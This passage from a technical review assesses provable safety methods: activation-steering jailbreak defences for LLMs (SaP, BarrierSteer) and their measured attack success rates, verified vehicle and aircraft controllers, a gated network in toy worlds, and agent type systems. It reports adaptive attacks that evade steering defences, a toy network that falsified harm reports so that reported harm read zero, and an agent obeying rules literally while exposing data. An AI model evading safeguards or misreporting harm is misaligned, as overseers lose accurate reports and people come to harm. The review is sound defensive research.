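SaP reduced the average success rate of nine attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. On Qwen2, one adaptive attack succeeded every time with or without SaP, while the other eight attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average with SaP. SaP reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on the other two models, from 60% to 2% on Llama2 and from 100% to 14% on Ministral. Chen and colleagues also report that many attacks made the steered Ministral model write incoherent text, which is unlikely to help a criminal but is not a refusal.

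### Control barrier functions

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, which replaces SaP's search with a formula and uses neural networks to draw curved boundaries. The method comes from control engineering, where the problem is to keep a moving system, such as a vehicle, within safe limits.

Let b be a function that is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and suppose that a controller can choose the velocity u at which the state h moves. The function b is a *control barrier function* if at every state the controller has some u for which

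db/dt = ∇b(h)·u ≥ −α b(h).

Here ∇b is the gradient, which points in the direction in which b increases fastest, and α is a positive constant. The general definition allows other functions of b on the right-hand side. If b is a vehicle's distance from a wall in metres, the vehicle may approach the wall at no more than αb metres per second, so it has to slow down as it gets closer.

If the controller satisfies this condition at every moment, the quantity e^(αt)·b can never fall, because its rate of change is e^(αt)(db/dt + αb) ≥ 0. It follows that

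b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−αt).

If the state starts in the safe set, b(0) is at least zero, so b(t) stays at least zero and the state never leaves. A set with this property is called *forward invariant*. If the state starts outside, b(0) is negative, and by the inequality the violation −b shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). Engineers use such proofs for physical systems whose equations of motion they know, at least approximately.

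### BarrierSteer's update and theorem

Tran and colleagues train several barrier functions b₁ to b_K, by default four, on hidden states from layer 20. They merge them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb_K(h))),

where κ controls how closely B follows the smallest of the barriers. B is never larger than the smallest one, so B(h) ≥ 0 ensures that every barrier is at least zero.

BarrierSteer treats each token as one unit of time, so the state's velocity is the difference between consecutive states, hₜ − hₜ₋₁. If any barrier is negative at hₜ, the method looks for the velocity u closest to this one that satisfies ∇B(hₜ)·u + αB(hₜ) ≥ 0. When the existing velocity already does so, nothing changes. Otherwise the solution is

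u = (hₜ − hₜ₋₁) + [−αB(hₜ) − ∇B(hₜ)·(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)] / ‖∇B(hₜ)‖² · ∇B(hₜ),

and the corrected state is h′ = hₜ₋₁ + u. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token in the researchers' benchmark, compared with 191 for SaP's search.

Their Theorem 1 has two assumptions:

- The barriers are smooth functions, which is true because of how the networks are built.
- Within one step, the hidden state moves regularly enough for the difference between consecutive states to describe its motion well.

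Under these assumptions, the update satisfies the barrier condition. A state with B ≥ 0 stays in the safe set locally, and outside it the violation V = −B satisfies

V(h′) ≤ e^(−α) V(h).

With α = 0.01, e^(−α) is about 0.99, so to first order the theorem requires the violation to shrink by only 1% per token. At that rate, the violation takes ln 2 / 0.01 ≈ 69 tokens to halve, and until it reaches zero, the model generates text from hidden states that its safety classifier labels unsafe.

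If the barrier is the flat boundary from the LiSeCo example, b(h) = w·h − 2.2, then the state (−1, 0) has b = −5.2. LiSeCo moves this state by 1.04 and reaches the boundary at once. If the previous token had the same state, BarrierSteer with α = 0.01 moves the current state by 0.01, which raises b only to about −5.15. With α = 1, both methods make the same correction.

The update is much stronger when a state has only just left the safe set. For a flat barrier, the corrected value is

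b(h′) = b(hₜ₋₁) − αb(hₜ).

If b was 1 at the previous token and is now −5.2, the correction brings it back to 1.05, which cancels the whole move. This may explain why even α = 0.001 cut the average success rate of standard attacks on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.9% to 0.2%.

### From the corrected state to the text

The theorem is about B, which the networks learn from examples. Tran and colleagues ran attacks based on 320 harmful behaviours and had an automated classifier label each reply as safe or unsafe. Every hidden state in a reply received the reply's label, so even a harmless opening phrase counts as unsafe if the reply later becomes harmful. The researchers justify this by saying that each state summarises the prompt and the text so far. For Gemma-2-9B, this produced 2.75 million labelled states, but they all came from the same 320 behaviours. The theorem does not limit how often B misjudges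 other kinds of harm.

The assumption about motion is also harder to justify for a language model than for a vehicle. A vehicle continues from wherever the controller has moved it. In a transformer, the first 20 layers compute a new state for each token, and BarrierSteer applies its correction after them. The correction can therefore affect the next token's state at layer 20 only by changing which token the model picks. If the correction doesn't change that token, the next state at layer 20 is also unchanged, and the 1% reductions don't accumulate. The figure of 69 tokens is based on the assumption that each state begins where the last correction ended. Tran and colleagues claim only a local, one-step approximation, and their method checks the barrier again at every token.

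Theorem 1 also does not cover the later layers or the choice of a token. The later layers receive the prompt's uncorrected hidden states as well as the corrected state.

Tran and colleagues call their guarantee conditional and say they offer no worst-case guarantee for the text. This is more careful than LiSeCo's guarantee about the output or SaP's conclusion "therefore safe".

### Standard and adaptive attacks

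Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful behaviours that they had kept out of training. They used nine standard attacks both to train the barriers and to test them. They used an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, only for testing. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Model | Standard attacks, undefended | Standard, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
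|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.00% | 70% | 67% | 53% (±23) |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.83% | 74% | 70% | 19.6% (±2.6) |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.28% | 72% | 76% | 1.6% (±0.9) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.66% | 62% | 63% | 24.8% (±1.8) |

These are excellent results on standard attacks, although zero failures on 80 independent behaviours are still compatible with a failure rate of 3.7%. Evidence also suggests that the correction itself helps, not just the detection of unsafe states. When the researchers used Gemma's barrier only to decide when to apply a fixed change to the hidden state, standard attacks still succeeded 18.2% or 12.5% of the time, depending on the change.

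The results against adaptive attacks vary far more. With BarrierSteer, almost no adaptive attacks succeeded on Llama2, but about half succeeded on Gemma, even though no standard attack succeeded on Gemma and the same theorem applies to both models.

The strength of the correction also matters, and the paper reports it inconsistently. The text gives α = 0.01 for these results, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 are identical to those in the appendix for α = 0.1. Only the Qwen2 figures match α = 0.01. With the weaker setting, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma (slightly more than on the undefended model), 61% on Ministral and 18.7% on Llama2.

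Stronger corrections didn't solve the problem on Gemma. With α between 0.01 and 1, standard attacks never succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% to 73% of the time. The 53% in the table is the lowest of the seven settings tested. Perhaps the attack found harmful states that B classifies as safe, or perhaps the corrected states still led to harmful text. The success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

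On Llama2, a defence without a theorem did nearly as well as BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack. Reminding the model in the prompt to behave responsibly reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. However, the model then refused 68% of harmless test prompts, compared with 43% under BarrierSteer and 42% without a defence.

SaP did much worse in Tran and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own. On Llama2, for example, its developers reported that adaptive attack success fell from 60% to 2%, but Tran and colleagues found no improvement. They explain that some of the earlier results included behaviours that had also appeared in training. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed, but a boundary that works only on behaviours seen in training would have failed to generalise from the labelled examples.

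### The price of a stronger correction

A larger α moves hidden states towards the safe set faster but disturbs the model more. The results for Qwen2-1.5B show this trade-off. MMLU measures general knowledge as the percentage of questions answered correctly, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

| α | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
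| undefended | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 2.67% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

At α = 1, the adaptive attack rarely succeeds, but the model refuses 77% of harmless prompts and loses almost a third of its MMLU score. A model this damaged would be hard to attack even if the boundary had little to do with harm. An α of 0.01 looks like a reasonable compromise, though accuracy on school mathematics problems still falls from 24.9% to 13.0%. SaP and two methods that apply a fixed change to the hidden state have similar losses on these problems, so the cause may not be specific to BarrierSteer.

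The same trade-off complicates an experiment on combining barriers. Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier on Qwen2-1.5B for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Used alone, a barrier reduced the share of harmful replies across all 14 kinds from 22.8% to an average of 4.7%, and all 14 merged reduced it to 0.86%. They consider this consistent with Theorem 1, because a state that satisfies the merged constraint satisfies every individual one.

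But even the barrier trained only on copyright violations reduced the overall share to 5.7%, which suggests that the barriers respond to something more general than their subjects. The experiment used α = 1, the setting at which the model in the previous table refused most harmless prompts, so some of the reduction may come from the model refusing more prompts of every kind.

The way the barriers were merged probably made the correction even stronger. When κ is small compared with 1 over the size of the barrier values, B is approximately the average barrier value minus ln(K)/κ. With 14 barriers and the experiment's κ of 0.01, this subtracts ln(14)/0.01 ≈ 264. Unless the barrier values are very large, the method then treats the state as hundreds of units outside the safe set and corrects it accordingly. This effect is much smaller with κ = 5, and 9.0% of replies were harmful at that setting.

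### Steering compared with training and blocking

Even with these gaps, a guarantee about hidden states would be worth having if steering protected models better than other methods. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared three steering methods with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Each method received the same amount of safety data, and the results were averaged over three models. The study did not test LiSeCo, SaP or BarrierSteer, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

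One well-known jailbreak succeeded 41% of the time without a defence and 2.7% after DPO. Two of the steering methods made almost no difference, leaving the rate at about 41%, while the third, flow-based steering, reduced it to 31%. Flow-based steering could match or beat DPO in some tests with a small, carefully chosen training set. However, DPO's protection was fragile. After further training on harmless data, the same jailbreak succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 60% for flow-based steering.

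Hidden states proved more useful for detecting harmful replies than for steering the model away from them. Guan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise harmful replies and replaced each reply it flagged with a refusal. For a 14-billion-parameter model whose DPO safety training had worn off, this lowered the average success rate of two jailbreaks from 50% to 4.2% and raised refusals of harmless prompts only from 10.8% to 12.4%. When the probe instead triggered stronger flow-based steering, the results were inconsistent, and some settings made attacks more successful.

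Blocking largely avoids the behaviour condition. Steering depends on the later layers turning an edited state into safe text, whereas a fixed refusal is safe whatever those layers would have done. However, the probe may not flag every harmful reply.

Chen and colleagues tried something similar with SaP's polytope, replacing a token with "Sorry" whenever the hidden state fell outside it. This reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 0% on both Llama2 and Ministral, compared with 2% and 14% for steering with the same polytope. But it blocked so many legitimate answers that Ministral's accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. On Qwen2, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time, which suggests that the polytope classified most harmful states as safe. Guan and colleagues did not use adaptive attacks, so their probe may also classify some harmful states as safe.

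## When the link from hidden state to behaviour can itself be proved

In control engineering, from which BarrierSteer borrows its barrier condition, proofs can cover the system's behaviour itself. Engineers can define a collision exactly, and they have equations for how a vehicle moves after each command, or at least limits on that movement.

Constructed guarantees come closest to guarantees of behaviour when researchers can formally define the unsafe outcome, calculate or bound what happens after the proved step, and state which situations the proof covers. Most examples are small controllers for cars and aircraft.

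### From a compressed state to the physical one

Searching for a barrier function becomes infeasible when a system has many variables. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies controllers that use a compressed description of the system. An encoder E turns the physical state x into a shorter list of numbers z = E(x), called the latent state. Engineers design the controller and its barrier function for z, and then need to know when a proof about z also holds for x.

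Let F(x) be the physical state one step later, with the controller running, and let G(z) be the next latent state according to the engineers' simplified model. The first condition is that the model predicts well. For every x in a stated domain D,

‖E(F(x)) − G(E(x))‖ ≤ γ.

So engineers get nearly the same answer whether they let the real system move and then encode the result, or encode first and let the model predict. The two answers differ by at most γ.

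Now suppose that b is a barrier function for the model, so that b(G(z)) ≥ (1 − α)b(z) for some α between 0 and 1, and that b changes by at most L times the distance between two latent states. For the real system it follows that

b(E(F(x))) ≥ (1 − α)b(E(x)) − Lγ.

If b(E(x)) is at least −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is at least −(1 − α)Lγ/α − Lγ = −Lγ/α. The real system's barrier value therefore never falls below −Lγ/α. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the barrier value can drop to −0.2 but no further, so the engineers have to choose a barrier for which every state with a value of at least −0.2 is safe.

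The second condition is that a latent state counts as safe only if the encoder maps no unsafe physical state to it. *Latent Safety Filters* warned that a safe and an unsafe situation can share one latent state. Under this condition, such a latent state counts as unsafe, so the proof stays valid, but the controller has to avoid some safe situations.

If an encoder maps every state to the origin and the model maps the origin to itself, then E(F(x)) and G(E(x)) are both zero for every x, and the first condition holds perfectly, with γ = 0. But if even one physical state is unsafe, the origin counts as unsafe. Since every physical state is encoded as the origin, the theorem then protects none of them.

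Lutkus and colleagues also have a theorem about stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state. The encoder maps that state to the origin. With the same useless encoder, the theorem guarantees only that E(x) stays at the origin, which is true even when the real system is falling over. They note that training a decoder to reconstruct x from z discourages such encoders, but the decoder does not appear in the theorems. Even with a good encoder, x can usually move in some directions without changing z, because z has fewer dimensions than x.

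Their clearest example has two cars driving on a flat surface. The physical state consists of six numbers, a two-number position and a heading for each car. The encoder reduces these to three numbers, two for the position of one car relative to the other and one for the heading of the controlled car. The other car drives straight ahead at constant speed. The cars must stay at least 4.5 units apart, even if an unknown disturbance pushes them together at up to 1 unit per second.

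Lutkus and colleagues let b be the distance minus 5 and use the continuous condition db/dt ≥ −αb with α = 2. At a distance of 4.5, b is −0.5, so the controller must move the cars apart at 1 unit per second or more. This cancels the worst disturbance, so the distance cannot fall below 4.5.

The encoder in this example is a formula the researchers chose, and the limit on the disturbance is an assumption. They had less success with a learned encoder. To balance a pole on a moving cart, they trained a network to compress four numbers into two and estimated γ by checking a grid of points, which they acknowledge does not rigorously verify it. The bound was also loose. It allowed a function that measures the distance from the target to stay as high as 3.13, while a more direct calculation gave 1.93 and the simulated system reached the target. They leave control from camera images to future work.

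### A proved envelope and a network checked against it

Researchers can also prove a statement about the whole network, from its inputs to its outputs, without choosing a hidden layer. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does this for networks whose inputs are measured quantities such as distances and speeds, using a method called VerSAILLE that combines two proofs.

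The first proof is about a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each situation without choosing among them. Engineers use differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, to prove that every controller obeying the envelope keeps the system safe forever. They do this by finding an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after every permitted action. In the second proof, a verification program shows that the network chooses a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant, so the network also keeps the system safe forever.

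Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate the idea with a car at position p that must stay above zero. At least once every T seconds, a controller chooses the car's velocity v. The envelope permits v if p + Tv > 0, and the invariant is p > 0. For a network g, the program therefore has to prove that

if p > 0, then p + T·g(p) > 0.

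Let T = 1, and suppose the network computes g(p) = −2·ReLU(p − 1). The car stands still up to p = 1. Beyond that, p + g(p) = 2 − p, which is positive only if p is below 2. From p = 3, the car would drive to −1. Testing the network only at positions below 2 would never reveal a failure, but a verification program would return a position such as p = 3 as a counterexample. If the network instead computes g(p) = −ReLU(p − 1), then p + g(p) is the smaller of p and 1, which is always positive. This network passes verification, and the car is safe however long it drives.

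Realistic envelopes contain polynomials, since braking distance grows with the square of speed, but most verification programs for networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which replaces each polynomial with linear bounds, passes the resulting queries to an existing program, and checks every apparent counterexample against the exact polynomial. This check is feasible because a ReLU network is linear within each small region of inputs. In one application, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while a simpler way of splitting the problem could have produced up to 39 trillion.

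That application was a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer checked eight cases, one for each previous advisory, which took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours each. They proved safety in the two cases where the pilot had last been advised not to climb or not to descend. In each of the other six, they found thousands of regions with unsafe advice. In one example, the advice switched from climbing to descending, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

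Even the two proofs cover only encounters where the other aircraft flies level. The researchers found counterexamples in both cases when they removed that restriction. The largest network they verified had 270 ReLU units, which makes it far smaller than a language model.

### A highway controller that passed a thousand tests

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated car on a single-lane highway. Their envelope compares the car's stopping distance with that of the car ahead. If both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop, and one at 20 metres per second needs 40. If the faster car is behind, the gap must exceed 50 metres plus the length of a car, and must be larger still if the faster car will not brake until its next decision. They proved that a car obeying this envelope never collides, however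 long the trip, even if its reaction time and braking power vary within set limits.

Neither of the two networks they trained stayed within the envelope. The first was trained in a simulator where other cars rarely braked hard, and it crashed in 996 of 1,000 tests in which the car in front made an emergency stop. The researchers then trained a smaller network on many more emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 such tests without a crash.

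This supports a crash rate below 0.3% by the zero-failure bound. But the verification program found 11,059 regions in which the second network broke the envelope. Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from points in those regions and observed 4,852 crashes with the simulator's normal traffic and 8,713 when the front car braked hard. The two results are compatible because the program searched all starting positions, while the tests only sampled them.

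These counterexamples correspond to real inputs, unlike the failing corners of Kezins and colleagues' boxes. Each counterexample gives the positions and speeds of two cars, and a simulation shows whether they crash.

The proof applies to a mathematical model of driving that the simulator did not match by default. The simulator's default "brake" action lowers the car's target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. The researchers had to change this setting before the proof could apply.

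They also found more than 200 cases in which the car crashed despite an emergency stop, although they had proved that this was impossible. The simulator computes motion in short time steps, and these crashes disappeared when the steps were made shorter, while nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained. Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, though a real road could differ from both, and they acknowledge that the reverse may be true in other projects.

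### Arithmetic on a real computer

The two-part proof also assumes that the network computes with real numbers. Rounding is a minor concern until someone proves the link to behaviour. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) show in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that even tiny errors can make a system unsafe despite a correct safety proof.

In their example, a robot at distance p from an obstacle can only move forwards or stand still. It may choose any velocity v ≥ 0 for which p − Tv ≥ 0, so it cannot pass the obstacle's edge before its next decision. This rule is provably safe over the real numbers.

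Suppose instead that T = 1 and that rounding can add up to 0.01 to the velocity. At a distance of 0.05, the robot sets its velocity to zero, but rounding may still move it forward by 0.01 at every step. It would then reach the obstacle after five steps and hit it on the sixth. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because this robot cannot reverse. A robot that can reverse stays safe if it sets v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest error. At p = 0, for example, it sets v = −δ.

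Teuber, Lohar and Beckert describe this as a game. One player chooses the control actions, the other chooses errors up to a fixed size, and the envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. An envelope for cruise control from the earlier VerSAILLE work was not robust to errors in the controller's output. The researchers modified it, proved it safe for errors up to a stated size, and used the program Daisy to generate network code whose rounding errors stay within that size.

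More precise arithmetic reduces the error but does not eliminate it. If a computer keeps ten binary digits after the point and cuts off the rest, each number can be off by up to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, and these errors can build up across operations. The error limit in the safety proof can also include errors in sensors and motors. Engineers can calculate the limit for rounding from the code, but they have to measure the limit for a worn motor.

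### A finite world with complete coverage

All these controllers have fixed weights. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, asks whether proved decisions can survive further training. The title refers to a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI should have "maternal instincts" towards people. Balogh studies the question in two artificial worlds small enough to check completely.

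In the first world, people ask for water and must receive it within two steps. The water may be poisoned. The network can hand it over, replace it, or earn a reward by working on its own task. In the second world, the network answers requests and must not say one particular harmful word. A *gate* reads the hidden state for each possible action and permits or blocks that action.

Because the worlds are finite and Balogh knows all their rules, he can calculate the correct permissions exactly. The calculation has to include later steps. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, working on the network's own task does no immediate harm, but it leaves only one step, which is too few to replace the water and hand it over. Balogh compared the correct gate with one based only on immediate harm. The second gate wrongly permitted the network's own task in 18 cases. In all 18, someone did not get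 water in time, even though a guarantee about the next step would have been true.

Every combination of situation and action belongs to one of 27 *roles* in the water world or 21 in the speech world. A role records, for instance, whether someone needs help and how much time is left, but not who the person is. The roles are therefore the same whether a world has two people or a hundred.

The theorem states when a gate can keep its decisions while the hidden states change. For each role i, let φᵢ be the hidden state with a 1 appended, and let yᵢ be +1 if the gate should permit the action and −1 if not. The gate has a list of weights v and permits an action when v·φᵢ ≥ 0. Balogh requires yᵢ(v·φᵢ) ≥ m for every role, so that no decision is too close to the threshold, and he limits the length of v to B. Let ρ be the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the vectors yᵢφᵢ. A suitable v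 exists exactly when

Bρ ≥ m.

Suppose the hidden state is one number, 1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a harmful one. The vectors yᵢφᵢ are then (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the line between them is at distance ρ = 1 from the origin. With m = 0.5 and B = 2, Bρ is 2 and the condition holds. If training moves the two hidden states to 0.1 and −0.1, ρ falls to 0.1 and Bρ to 0.2, which is less than m, so no permitted v meets the requirement.

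After each proposed training step, Balogh's rule searches for new gate weights that satisfy the condition. If there are none, it tries smaller steps, and if those also fail, it discards the update. Every certified decision therefore survives any sequence of updates, which is nearly true by definition because the rule rejects any update that would break one. The guarantee about behaviour also requires two assumptions, that the hidden state depends only on the role and that the certificate includes every role that can occur. Under these assumptions, the gate permits exactly the correct actions in every reachable situation, whatever reward the network learns to pursue.

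Balogh tested the rule by training the hidden states of harmless and harmful replies towards each other. In one of three runs, the rule accepted 48 updates and rejected 72. All three protected networks kept every required decision, and they caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes that covered every starting state with two to four people. Without protection, two of the gates came to forbid every action in some states, and the third permitted the harmful word 18 times.

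There are only 48 roles, so a complete test of the gate is also a proof, and people who favour either method have no reason to disagree here. The proof no longer covers every case once the world contains something the roles leave out. When Balogh allowed two people to ask for water at once, the old gate permitted 8 unsafe actions in a world with two people and 96 in a world with four. The rule also reliably preserves decisions whether or not they are right.

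The definition of harm must also refer to the person's actual condition rather than to reports of it. In another experiment, Balogh gave the network an action that falsified the report of what had happened to the person. When the gate learned from reports, the reported harm was zero while the real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. When it learned from the person's actual condition, harm stayed at the unavoidable level.

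A large language model receives sentences instead of roles, so it would have to work out who needs help and what each action would lead to, however the situation is worded. Balogh leaves open whether a large model forms such a description of the situation internally. He also assumes that the gate and the update rule are protected, and has no general result on whether a network that could remove them would keep them.

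### What the proofs take for granted

In each of these cases, someone has written down in advance what a language model's developers would have to discover.

| Case | Unsafe outcome | What limits the next state | Situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars (Lutkus and colleagues) | distance below 4.5 | equations of motion, disturbance of at most 1 | other car drives straight at constant speed |
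| Aircraft (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) | near-collision | equations for vertical flight | other aircraft flies level |
| Highway (Prebet and colleagues) | gap shorter than a car | limits on speed, braking and reaction time | one lane |
| Water and speech (Balogh) | late or poisoned water, harmful word | complete list of possible next states | 48 roles |

A chatbot's developers could perhaps fill in the second column for a narrow rule, such as never printing a certain password. The other two columns are harder to fill in, and a larger verification program would not do it.

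### Rules on actions

Prebet and colleagues' first network failed verification, but they could still use it safely in simulation with a filter that checked each action against the envelope before it took effect. One version of the filter replaced a forbidden action with a fallback such as braking, and another chose the permitted action that the network rated highest. In the tests with emergency stops, both versions reduced the crash rate from 99.6% to zero. The filter does not use hidden states, so its guarantee does not depend on what the network has learned, and the network can remain a black box, as in the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.

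The filter removes forbidden actions completely, so the network cannot select them whatever the reward. Balogh compares this with subtracting a penalty from the reward for a harmful action. If helping someone earns 3 and the penalty for harm is 1,000, the network selects the harmful action once the reward for its own task exceeds 1,003. No finite penalty is large enough for every possible reward.

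Software agents allow a similar approach. An agent acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or send a message, and it can call them by writing a short program. A *type system* is a set of rules that a computer checks a program against before running it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses one to exclude forbidden effects whatever the model computes. Suppose the rules deny network access to the part of a program that handles medical records. The checker then rejects every program in which that part contains code to send data over the network, whether the model wrote the code by mistake, because of a jailbreak or with some aim of its own.

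The coverage condition used for hidden states is met automatically, because the check applies to every program the agent submits. The behaviour condition holds by definition if "safe" means that no forbidden effect occurs. The guarantee depends on the checker and the system that runs the programs working correctly, and on the agent having no other way to act. It does not cover the content of permitted actions. If the agent may write to a colleague, the type system does not prevent it from writing something false or cruel, and nearly all the harm a text-only chatbot could do is of this kind.

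People also have to turn what they want into formal rules. An employer might tell an agent not to share customer data with outsiders. Someone then has to decide whether a contractor is an outsider and whether an average calculated from customer records counts as customer data. If the formal rule only blocks messages to external addresses, an agent can obey it and still save the records in a folder that outsiders can open. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) concedes that translating ordinary language into a formal policy brings the mapping problem back. The task is now to show that the rules match what the employer meant, rather than that a region of hidden-state vectors corresponds to harm. The rules are at least readable, so the employer can check whether they cover shared folders before the agent starts work.
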